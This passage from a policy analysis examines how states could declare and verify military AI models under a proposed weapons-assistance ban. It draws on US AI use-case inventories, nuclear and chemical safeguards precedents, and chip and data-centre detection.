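The main harm of a domestic exemption is that it leaves a government without the registers, reporting duties and experienced staff it would need to declare its models. South Korea's president could already order the defence ministry to list its models. Compelling the ministry's suppliers to do the same would be harder if, as the 33 lawmakers say, no law specifically regulates defence AI. The separate law that the strategy committee is considering could include a duty to report, which would be far easier to add now than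 after a treaty is in force.

In the EU, information about military models would be split between the Commission, which supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, and the member states, which each know what their own forces have done with their copies of those models. A French declaration would have to combine both sets of information, but the AI Act doesn't require either side to do that for military models.

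How governments have negotiated is better evidence than the law that exempt models will go undeclared. The governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention, an international treaty, excluded defence entirely. Some of them would also negotiate a weapons-assistance ban, and their defence ministries would presumably ask for the same exclusion. The comparison is imperfect because the convention is mainly about human rights and democracy, where military models can look like a side issue, whereas they are central to a weapons treaty. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons apply above all to armed forces, although nuclear safeguards do have military exclusions.

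Governments that want the declarations to include military models will therefore have to insist on this in the ban's text, and the words "all models" will not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member to pass implementing laws and set up a national authority. A ban on weapons assistance could require the same before the first declaration is due, including an explicit power to collect information from defence ministries and their contractors. If a state refused to create that power, the other parties would at least know, before relying on its declaration, that its officials had no way to complete it.

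## Public inventories of government AI and what they leave out

An official listing a government's AI models would probably start with any list the government already keeps. In the United States that would be the federal use-case inventory, a public list of the tasks for which civilian agencies use AI. In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to compile it in Executive Order 13960, and two years later Congress made this a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act. Agencies have filed several rounds and auditors have checked some of them, so there is good evidence of how such a list would work as a national declaration.

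### How the inventory works

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its mission, its decisions or the public's benefit. Agencies must list use cases that are in development, on trial, in operation or newly retired. If they are unsure whether something qualifies, they should include it.

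Each entry gives the responsible office, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and its start date. The agency also reports whether a vendor or its own staff built the system, and what data was used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model. It must answer further questions about "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

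Twenty common tasks go on a shorter form, where an agency certifies once that its staff use commercial AI for them. Most are routine, such as sorting email and taking notes in meetings, but they also include writing code, searching the agency's own information and managing the security of computer systems. A treaty shouldn't copy this shortcut, because writing code and searching internal information, though unremarkable in an ordinary office, could be much of the help that a language model gives a designer in a weapons laboratory.

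Agencies had to send OMB their 2025 entries by 22 December 2025 and publish whatever they could release by 28 January 2026. A 43-day government shutdown had pushed back the original deadlines.

### The 2025 count and its revisions

OMB's combined list for 2025 has 3,611 AI use cases from 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial.

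The 2024 figure was provisional. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after submissions were due, and OMB kept adding late ones. The final count was 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The rise from that count to 2025 was 69%, the same figure as in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Brookings counts only 41 agencies with use cases in 2025. The other 15 may have submitted only the short form or a notice that they use no AI.

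Even the 69% figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's inventory went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. According to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA had started to include research and development. The Department of Energy's total rose by 330%, to 340 entries. It had also jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to a clearer definition of research, and then fallen. A foreign analyst who read NASA's filings as declarations would conclude that the agency had expanded its AI more than twentyfold in a year, when it had mainly changed what it reported.

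### The exclusions, applied to one model

OMB's guidance has five exclusions that matter for a ban on weapons assistance. The reasoning model that Los Alamos runs on its Venado supercomputer is a good test of them because the laboratory's public announcement leaves no doubt that the model exists.

The Department of Defense is exempt from reporting any of its AI uses to OMB or publishing them, so a Pentagon chatbot that drafts travel forms is left out along with models on secret networks. The exemption doesn't cover the model on Venado, because Los Alamos works for NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy. The inventory treats that department as a civilian agency.

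Intelligence agencies are exempt in the same way. The Department of Energy has an intelligence office, whose AI uses would be left out of the inventory, but the weapons programme at Los Alamos is not part of that office. This exemption would therefore not cover the model either, except for any work it does for the intelligence office.

The exclusion for national security systems covers AI used as a component of such a system, whichever agency owns the system. US law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, and those that agencies must protect at all times under the rules for classified information. Venado is on a classified network, so the exclusion almost certainly covers its model, and the Department of Energy would not have to report it even to OMB. If the department used the same model on an unclassified network, it would normally have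 to report that use.

If Venado were unclassified, the exclusion for basic and applied research might apply, since most people would consider a study of how plutonium ages to be research. But agencies must still report research that aims to produce an AI application for their own use, influences decisions about individuals, or has an approved path into operations. A model that laboratory staff consult every day looks like an application, so the department should probably list it, although an official could reasonably argue for leaving it out.

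Finally, an agency may report an entry to OMB but withhold it from the public. It may do so only where the law protects the information, for example under a Freedom of Information Act exemption, and it must still publish whatever details it can. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold an entry to prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. The Department of Energy's *DOE Agency Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2022) shows an earlier form, with one column for whether to withhold a use from the public and another for the explanation. The explanation went into an internal government inventory along with the entry. Restricted Data would qualify for withholding, but it would be hard to justify hiding the whole entry for a model that Los Alamos has described in a press release.

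Withholding an entry from the public harms verification much less than the other exclusions do, because someone outside the agency still receives the entry and the reason for its secrecy. A treaty could work similarly, with a full declaration for a small group of cleared inspectors and a shorter one for everyone else. Under the exclusion for national security systems, however, OMB has no entry to give those inspectors.

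### What the Department of Energy reports

The Department of Energy's *DOE Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2022) covers the department's civilian laboratories in some detail. Many entries come from Idaho National Laboratory, which mostly works on civilian nuclear power. One project would use sensors and machine learning to monitor solvent extraction, a chemical process for separating metals, partly to keep track of special nuclear material. Other projects prepare malware for automated analysis or help to reverse-engineer software.

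These projects appear to be defensive or commercial, and the department evidently felt able to publish them. They still fall within the area that a ban on weapons assistance would cover, since an attacker could use some of the same knowledge. So at least some sensitive uses can be declared despite secrecy. But the descriptions are too vague to verify. "Machine learning" is such a broad term that an inspector couldn't use it to identify a file on a server.

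At least one entry from 2025 concerns the weapons complex. The department uses a commercial tool from Dataminr to alert staff to incidents around NNSA sites and its other locations, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. The entry does not explain how the department limits the tool's risks. A foreign government also could not learn anything about how the laboratories design warheads from a tool of this kind.

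The Department of Energy discloses more about its AI models outside its inventory. Its *AI*, a public page on national security, describes models that greatly speed up the simulations used to maintain the nuclear stockpile. *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, the download page for the 2025 spreadsheet, directs readers to the Genesis Mission for information on large AI models for science, energy and security. Pages like these, and documents that journalists obtain through freedom-of-information requests, can reveal models that the department does not have to include in the inventory.

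Under the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), every component answers an annual request for inventory entries through an online tool that checks for errors and sends each answer to a manager for approval. Headquarters then reviews the results before submitting them. These checks should catch blank fields and inconsistent answers, but they are much less likely to catch a model that nobody reported, because they start from what the components send in.

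Contractors run Los Alamos and most of the other national laboratories, and the plan groups the laboratories with "non-governmental entities" in its rules for the department's AI board. Officials in Washington would therefore depend on the contractors to report any models there. OMB does tell agencies to include in their inventories any AI that third parties develop or buy for them.

### A list of uses is not a list of models

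The inventory counts uses rather than models, so it would not be a good declaration even without its exclusions. Government Executive found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25. Copilot is a product, and Microsoft can change the model behind it, so the 102 entries could refer to one model or several. Fifty offices that use one model for fifty tasks could produce fifty entries. An agency that downloaded an open model and stored it for no particular purpose would have no use to report, so the model would not appear in the inventory.

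Retired uses are also a problem, because an agency reports them once and may then drop them from later inventories. That is reasonable for a list of what agencies do, but the model's weights may still be on a server, and staff could quickly start using them again. Replacing a model can also be hard to spot. After the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, an office could have kept the same document-summarising tool but switched to another company's model. The inventory entry might change only in the vendor's name.

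The fields on OMB's form do not fill these gaps:

| What a declaration would need | What the inventory asks for |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Vendor's name, and the name of the authorised computer system |
| Number and location of copies of the weights | Nothing |
| How the agency altered the model | Data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate it |
| Which requests the model refuses | Nothing |
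| Results of tests for weapons assistance | For deployed high-impact uses, whether testing took place before deployment |
| What people use it for | Purpose, expected benefits and outputs |

Suppose Marova copied this form for its defence ministry. The ministry could truthfully report that it uses a coding model from a named software firm to find security flaws in military systems. Its answer to the question about data should reveal that it fine-tuned the model on records of past intrusions, which is the most useful thing an inspector could learn from the entry. But nothing on the form would prompt the ministry to mention that it had also trained the model to stop refusing requests.

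The inventory can leave these details out and still serve its own purpose, because someone who is refused a benefit wants to know what part AI played in the decision and has little use for a hash of the weights. A declaration could keep the inventory's questions about purpose, whose answers inspectors would need to judge whether a use is permitted, and link them to a separate register with one entry for each version of each model.

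### What the auditors found

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, compared the 20 civilian inventories for 2022 with the official instructions and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some agencies had left out required facts, such as whether a system was in use yet, and two had listed things that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Energy, one of the 15, accepted GAO's recommendation to correct its inventory and expected to finish by the end of 2024.

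Brookings found that gaps remained in 2025, with agencies leaving out some required risk information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Some agencies still don't give their entries the fixed identifiers that would let readers follow a system from year to year.

These findings mostly concern the quality of the entries. An auditor can see a blank field by reading the inventory, but has to search the agency itself to find a model with no entry. The audits are therefore decent evidence that the inventories are often incorrect or unfinished, but weak evidence of how many uses are missing. Carelessness and confusion seem to explain most of the errors, since a civilian agency gains little by hiding a tool that sorts email. A treaty partner would have to expect the same mistakes in an honest declaration and find a way to distinguish them from cheating.

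GAO addressed missing entries more directly when it examined the Pentagon. Although the Department of Defense is outside the public inventory, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center gave Congress a "baseline inventory" in April 2021. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this had 685 entries, each a project or budget line that included some AI. The center left out all classified activities and those paid for from operations and maintenance funds, and it could not estimate how many activities were missing.

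The center said that its staff had built the inventory from budget documents, and that the documents for the missing categories had not been fully converted into machine-readable form. AI also had no separate budget line, and the 39 defence organisations that GAO surveyed had no consistent definition of it. So the Pentagon could not give a complete list even to Congress. Officials said that a second phase would cover classified work, but the official leading the project warned that the information might still be incomplete.

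GAO has since closed its recommendation that the Pentagon fully plan the inventory, because the department sent OMB a suitable roadmap after a 2023 presidential order. The closure is evidence that a plan exists, but the inventory itself may still be incomplete. A related recommendation, to settle which defence organisation is responsible for what in AI, is still open. In August 2026 officials told GAO they expected to finish that work by April 2027.

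### Internal lists for secret systems

A more relevant list should have come from the framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. For a short time, the framework required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses of AI in national security systems every year, for use inside the government. Its examples of high-impact AI included some work with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so the inventory might have included a model like the one on Venado.

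That requirement lost its legal basis in June 2026, when Trump signed a new memorandum rescinding Biden's, as FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo* reports. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum has no comparable framework. The memorandum does lack one, but replacement rules may exist elsewhere. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* notes that agencies were to receive new guidance on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, which would have been around September. It is unclear whether the guidance brings back an inventory. Agencies may also have kept their existing lists, since officials need something similar to manage contracts and security approvals.

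Congress has partly filled the gap for the Pentagon. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to set up a team that will assess the AI models it uses under a common framework. To do this, the team must find out which models the department uses, so it may end up with the best list in the government. But the requirement to assess models doesn't oblige the team to list every one, and it doesn't cover the nuclear weapons laboratories, which belong to a different department. It is also unclear whether the intelligence agencies now have any binding duty to keep an inventory.

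Unless such internal lists exist, American officials preparing a declaration would first have to ask each agency which models it runs on its national security systems.

### British transparency records

Britain publishes records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Each record covers one algorithmic tool and describes who owns it, how it works, which model and data it relies on, and what could go wrong. These records are closer to what a declaration needs than the American list of uses, because they often show what kind of model is involved.

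The scope is narrower, though. Departments must publish records for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect it, with exemptions for national security. A model that helps British scientists design a warhead would do neither, so it would probably be out of scope even without the exemptions. To cover such models, Britain would have to extend the standard to tools that only its own staff use.

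## Why a declaration needs a baseline

Even if a government corrected every error in its AI inventory, other states would still not know whether the inventory was complete. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced the same problem for decades, so they establish a baseline, the first agreed account of what a state holds, and check later declarations against it.

### How a correct declaration can be incomplete

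A declaration can be correct about every model it lists and still leave most models out. Suppose a ministry has 20 AI models and declares five, giving the right version, location and test results for each. Inspectors check all five and find no mistakes. They can't tell that the declaration covers only 25% of the ministry's models, because they don't know about the other 15, and inspecting the same five again wouldn't reveal them.

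Suppose the ministry lists six models the following year. If the other parties had verified that the first list was complete, they would know that the sixth model was new, and they could ask who trained it and on which machines. Without a verified first list, the sixth could just as well be an old model that the ministry had hidden the year before.

With a good baseline, inspectors only have to explain changes. But an incomplete baseline does harm, because a model left out of it can be left out of every later declaration without creating an inconsistency. The Pentagon's 2021 "baseline inventory", for example, left out classified work, so comparing later lists with it would not have exposed the same omission.

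The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Its standard agreement with these countries gives it the right and the obligation to verify the correctness and completeness of their declarations (IAEA, 2013). Checks on correctness give other states confidence that nobody has diverted declared material, and checks on completeness that there is no undeclared activity. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, inspectors historically began with correctness, and they cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state. This is a serious limitation because a state with something to hide is the least likely to co-operate.

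### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its declared research reactors and found it where Iraq had said it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at undeclared sites and partly in buildings that inspectors did not routinely visit at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered most of the programme. Their earlier reports on the reactor fuel had been accurate, but other governments had taken them as evidence about the whole country.

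South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted others to believe its declaration. It joined the treaty in July 1991 and submitted its first inventory that October. From the 1970s until 1990 it had run an enrichment plant without international inspection, so a count of the uranium in its stores could not show whether it had kept some back. The inspectors therefore went through the plant's operating and production records, calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declared stock.

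The inspectors' first calculations left a discrepancy in uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in bombs, so they had to look more closely at the plant's records and waste. Then, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The government opened the former weapons sites and records to the inspectors, who eventually found the declared stock consistent with what the plant had produced. This finding was not proof, because errors in the old measurements could conceal some material. South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons design documents but had kept its uranium records. The case shows that inspectors can build a credible baseline after the fact if the state co-operates and has kept its production records.

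The main response to Iraq's undeclared work was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997 and most states have since accepted. The agency already had the right to check all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but it didn't have enough information and access to use that right well. Under the protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take swabs that reveal traces of uranium or plutonium.

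A state that wants to hide an enrichment plant must therefore also hide the factory that makes its machines and the mine that feeds it, or explain where their output goes. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) traces the development of inspections through the protocol to the "State-level concept", in which the agency assesses a country as a whole rather than facility by facility. An AI treaty could similarly require states to declare what models depend on, such as data centres and large chip purchases, so that these declarations can be compared with the list of models.

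### Two kinds of military exclusion

Nuclear inspections also have exclusions for military activity, and they differ in how much they leave in the account.

Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban. Submarine reactor fuel is the usual example, and Australia and Brazil have both opened talks with the IAEA on arrangements for theirs. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) traces the clause to the committee that negotiated the standard agreement. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but allows other military uses, so the committee had to provide for material put to those uses.

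A state that withdraws material from inspection must tell the agency about the activity, confirm that it will not use the material in a weapon, and agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. In return, the state does not need the agency's approval for the military activity or have to share classified knowledge of it. Inspectors can't see into the submarine, but they know how much uranium went into the programme and can ask about it later.

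The national-security exclusion in the US version of the Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, goes further. The United States accepted the whole model protocol except where applying it would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to related places and information. In practice the United States decides which activities qualify, and it can leave them out of its declaration entirely, so nobody has a total to check.

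This exclusion does little damage to nuclear inspections, because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons and the agency isn't trying to show that the country has none. A ban on weapons assistance would apply to every party's models, so the same clause could exclude the models the other parties most wanted to know about. Paragraph 14 is the better precedent, because Marova could withdraw a model for a secret but permitted use and the account would still show when it did so and which ministry was responsible. But Marova could keep a copy of the model in civilian use after withdrawing it, which is impossible with a kilogram of uranium moved to a submarine. It could also make fifty copies of the withdrawn model, so reporting the number of copies once would not be enough.

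### Syria's declaration after thirteen years

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under President Bashar al-Assad, and declared a stockpile. The OPCW's May 2026 report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, records the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities. Yet it concludes that the declaration cannot be considered accurate and complete.

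Since 2014 the OPCW's inspectors had reported 26 outstanding issues with Syria's declaration. By May 2026 they had resolved seven. The remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme, though some of these may well have had nothing to declare. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025 and thought at least four might qualify for declaration.

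After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave the inspectors access and documents, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The inspectors had known for over a decade that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, but knowing this had not been enough to find the weapons.

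Syria then amended its declaration. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), published by the Syrian state news agency, reports that the additions included a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents. The agency has an interest in making the new government look co-operative, but the OPCW's director-general has confirmed its most important claim, that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August (*OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

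The baseline was still unsettled at the end of 2026. In early September a UN (2026) briefing to the Security Council described the remaining issues as "of serious concern". By mid-October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*), and these have to be read. The other members did not wait for a complete declaration before rewarding co-operation. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*). That seems sensible, because a government that admits its predecessor's omissions should be better off than one that keeps quiet.

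Evidence can also disappear while inspectors are trying to build a baseline. The OPCW reports that 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a location near Aleppo, and that the Syrian army opened an investigation. The organisation has repeatedly asked Syria to preserve the sites, the archives and any electronic devices found there. A ministry could delete an AI model far more easily than it could move 75 cylinders, so a treaty would need a duty to keep records from before the first declaration was due.

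### What an AI baseline would contain

An AI baseline would have to settle what counts as one item, what date the count applies to, who is responsible for it, how to treat altered versions and what evidence to keep. Suppose Marova's defence ministry retrains its coding model on the 15th of every month with new records of network intrusions and deletes the previous version a week later. It files its declaration on 1 January each year.

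The unit of account is what one entry in the declaration stands for. The ministry could count sets of weights, named versions or deployed systems, and each choice would produce a different count for the same year.

| Unit of account | New entries in the year | What the ministry could change without a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| One distinct set of weights | 12 | The filters, tools and secret documents around the model |
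| One named version | As many as the ministry chooses | The weights, if it keeps the name |
| One deployed system, including its tools and data | None, if the ministry treats retraining as maintenance | The weights, and any copies in storage |

Weights are the best basic unit for a declaration because an inspector can identify them exactly. A named version is useful for talking about a model but would make a poor unit, since the ministry picks the names. But a public model connected to a secret archive may be more dangerous than a retrained one, so each entry should also list the systems that use the weights.

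A single cut-off date would work badly for this model. Each declaration would list only the version from the previous 15 December. The 11 versions trained between January and November would never be declared, even though the ministry would have declared everything it held on 1 January both times. The baseline should therefore give the stock on one date, followed by a continuous log of every version created, received, sent or deleted. The first declaration should also cover roughly the preceding year. Otherwise a ministry could lend a copy of a model to an ally, delete its own copy in December and start with a clean list. South Africa had dismantled its weapons before it joined the treaty, so inspectors had to examine the past as well as the present.

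A named office also has to take responsibility for each entry, because the ministry's team may retrain the model while a contractor runs the servers and the software firm that sold the original weights supplies updates. The simplest rule is that whoever can decide to alter, copy or delete the weights must report them to the national authority. The IAEA's standard nuclear agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control "anywhere". The same wording in an AI treaty would cover a Marovan military model on a cloud server abroad. The country with the server might have to declare the model too, which would be useful because the two declarations could be checked against each other.

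Derived versions are the hardest item. If every alteration creates a new entry, the ministry has to report 12 entries a year for one model, and the three American nuclear laboratories would have to report dozens for a single federated training project. Exempting small alterations by setting a threshold for computing power would fail, as the Army's TRACLM model shows. Its final training run used four chips for 26 hours. Even at their top rated speed for this kind of work, about 312 trillion operations a second each, the chips would have performed only about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than an eighty-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training away a model's refusals could take even less computing power.

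A treaty also cannot rely on the hash of the weights to identify the alterations that matter. Converting a model to a more compact number format changes the hash completely but may hardly change the model's answers. But engineers can also fine-tune a model by adding an adapter, a small extra file that changes its behaviour without changing the original weights, so an inspector who hashed only the original file would find a match.

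A better rule would require every derived version, including adapters, to be registered but only some to be tested. Each entry could be a single line with the parent model's hash, the new hash, the date, the general type of training data and whether the purpose was to change what the model refuses. The ministry's software could generate most of this automatically. Full tests would be due when the purpose or the type of data changed, and inspectors could pick a few other versions to test at random. Marova's monthly updates would create little work for the ministry, and inspectors could easily spot an entry whose parent was missing from the register.

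The ministry would also have to keep old versions long enough for someone to test them. Storing a year's 12 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, at about 130 gigabytes each, would take less than 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. But the archive would be worth stealing. The ministry could encrypt it and keep it in its own vault, but for a model trained on warhead data even that might be too risky, and the treaty might have to allow sealed logs instead.

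Honest governments will make mistakes in their first declarations, as most American civilian agencies did in their inventories. A treaty could give each state a year or two to correct its baseline without penalty, if it explains every change. After that, the other parties could reasonably treat an undeclared model as a possible violation. A state that had deliberately hidden models could also use this period to declare them, which would be a good outcome.

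### Accounting without a conserved quantity

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that no choice of unit can give to AI. Uranium and plutonium don't appear from nowhere, and when they leave a store they have to go somewhere. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) places accounting for nuclear material "at the core" of its inspections. At the end of each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

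$$\text{unaccounted} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plutonium store opens the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should close with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may be measurement error, and inspectors can estimate how large that error should be. They can also compare the store's record of the 30 kg shipment with the receiving plant's. The agency treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a 2 kg difference is worth investigating but probably not an emergency.

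No such equation works for AI models, because a ministry can copy or delete a set of weights without changing any other entry in the account. A state that starts with four models, receives none and ends with four may have had forty in between. The South African method would also fail if the ministry kept no logs, because the finished weights don't show how many other models the same computers produced.

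The best partial substitute for the closing stock is a sealed fingerprint. A plain hash of a secret model has a weakness: if Marova's ministry uses a public model unchanged, anyone can hash the public file, see that the two hashes match and learn what the ministry runs. Marova can prevent this by joining a long random number to the file before hashing it:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, w)$$

Here $w$ is the file of weights, $r$ is Marova's secret random number, $\|$ means joining the two, and $H$ is the hash function. Marova deposits $c$ with the treaty body on the baseline date. Years later, if inspectors are entitled to check that entry, Marova gives them $r$ and lets them run the calculation on the file. In practice Marova couldn't find a different file that produced the same $c$, so a match shows that this was the model it registered. Before the check, the other parties can learn essentially nothing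 about the model from $c$.

A sealed fingerprint proves that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete, since Marova could still deposit three fingerprints for four models. The fingerprints would help if a hidden model came to light later, as Syria's bombs did. Inspectors could check the file against every entry in the register, so Marova could not pretend to have declared it. How much this deters Marova depends on how likely someone is to find or leak the file.

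Chips come closer to a conserved quantity. They are physical, only a few companies make the advanced ones, and each can carry a serial number. Inspectors could add up the time available on a state's declared chips and compare it with the logs of its training runs and other work. If Marova's ministry has 64 chips, a 30-day month gives it 64 × 720 = 46,080 chip-hours. The logs have to account for all of those hours, whether the chips were training a model, answering questions or idle.

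This balance would reveal a secret attempt to train a large model on declared chips, but it is far too coarse to reveal fine-tuning. If the logs were accurate to 2%, the error would be about 920 chip-hours a month. TRACLM's final run took 104 chip-hours, so the ministry could hide almost nine runs of that size within the error every month.

Researchers have proposed a stricter way to check that the logs match the weights. A developer saves the model at intervals during training, and an inspector picks one interval at random, repeats the training with the same data and checks that it produces the next saved version. This would make it hard to invent a false training history for a declared model. But the inspector, or a machine that both sides trust, would need access to the training data, which in Marova's case consists of records of attacks on its own networks.

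The chip balance needs a baseline, because inspectors can only add up the time on chips they know about. A state that kept a room of chips out of the first count could train models there for years while the accounts for its declared chips balanced every month. The other parties would have to find the room, or find evidence of it in sales records and electricity use.

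## Finding models that a state has not declared

An AI model is only a file, so it leaves almost no traces outside the building where it is kept. Other governments therefore have to look for the things it depends on, such as chips, which can be traced through their sale, the electricity they use and the heat they give off. This works well for models that need a huge amount of hardware and badly for models that need little.

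Researchers often measure this hardware in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip, and convert other chips into "H100 equivalents" by computing speed.

### Chip records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should rely more on tracking chips than on hunting for secret data centres. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so no single building has to be large. The supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could follow new chips from the factory to the customer.

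Chips already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

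That million is a judgement by Koopmanschap and Barten, who use it as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster would be that big only if one owner had collected all the missing chips. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. The figures also leave out consumer graphics chips, which Ruiz and Sell thought could already fine-tune fairly large models.

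Suppliers' documents can fill some of the gaps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and let foreign inspectors check samples. They expect that even classified government programmes bought most of their chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggled chips are an exception, and they estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

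Even a perfect sales record shows only who bought an AI server, not how they will use it. If Marova's defence ministry buys one, the invoice looks the same whether the ministry wants to translate documents or write attack code.

### Satellites, heat and electricity

A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide. A standard server with eight of these chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the whole site needs about 130 megawatts before cooling. That takes heavy power lines, which show up even on commercial satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip to work out how detection gets harder as sites shrink:

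| H100 equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Can others find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | A large industrial site with major power lines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much less often |
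| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Practically never |

Cooling is the best clue to an undeclared cluster of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves a much bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Large sites also give off waste heat that looks distinctive on infrared images. Both clues are weaker for a cluster of 1,000 chips, because thousands of ordinary buildings have similar cooling.

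Koopmanschap and Barten support their cut-off with a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that identifies data centres on satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, so the test is weak evidence of exactly where the limit lies. Intelligence agencies have better images and can combine them with other sources, so they can presumably find smaller facilities.

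Electricity records offer a separate check, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so steady demand alone does not identify a data centre. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough that investigators could realistically examine each one. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. Utilities hold the records, so a foreign government usually needs the host state's co-operation to see them. A site with its own generator may not appear in them.

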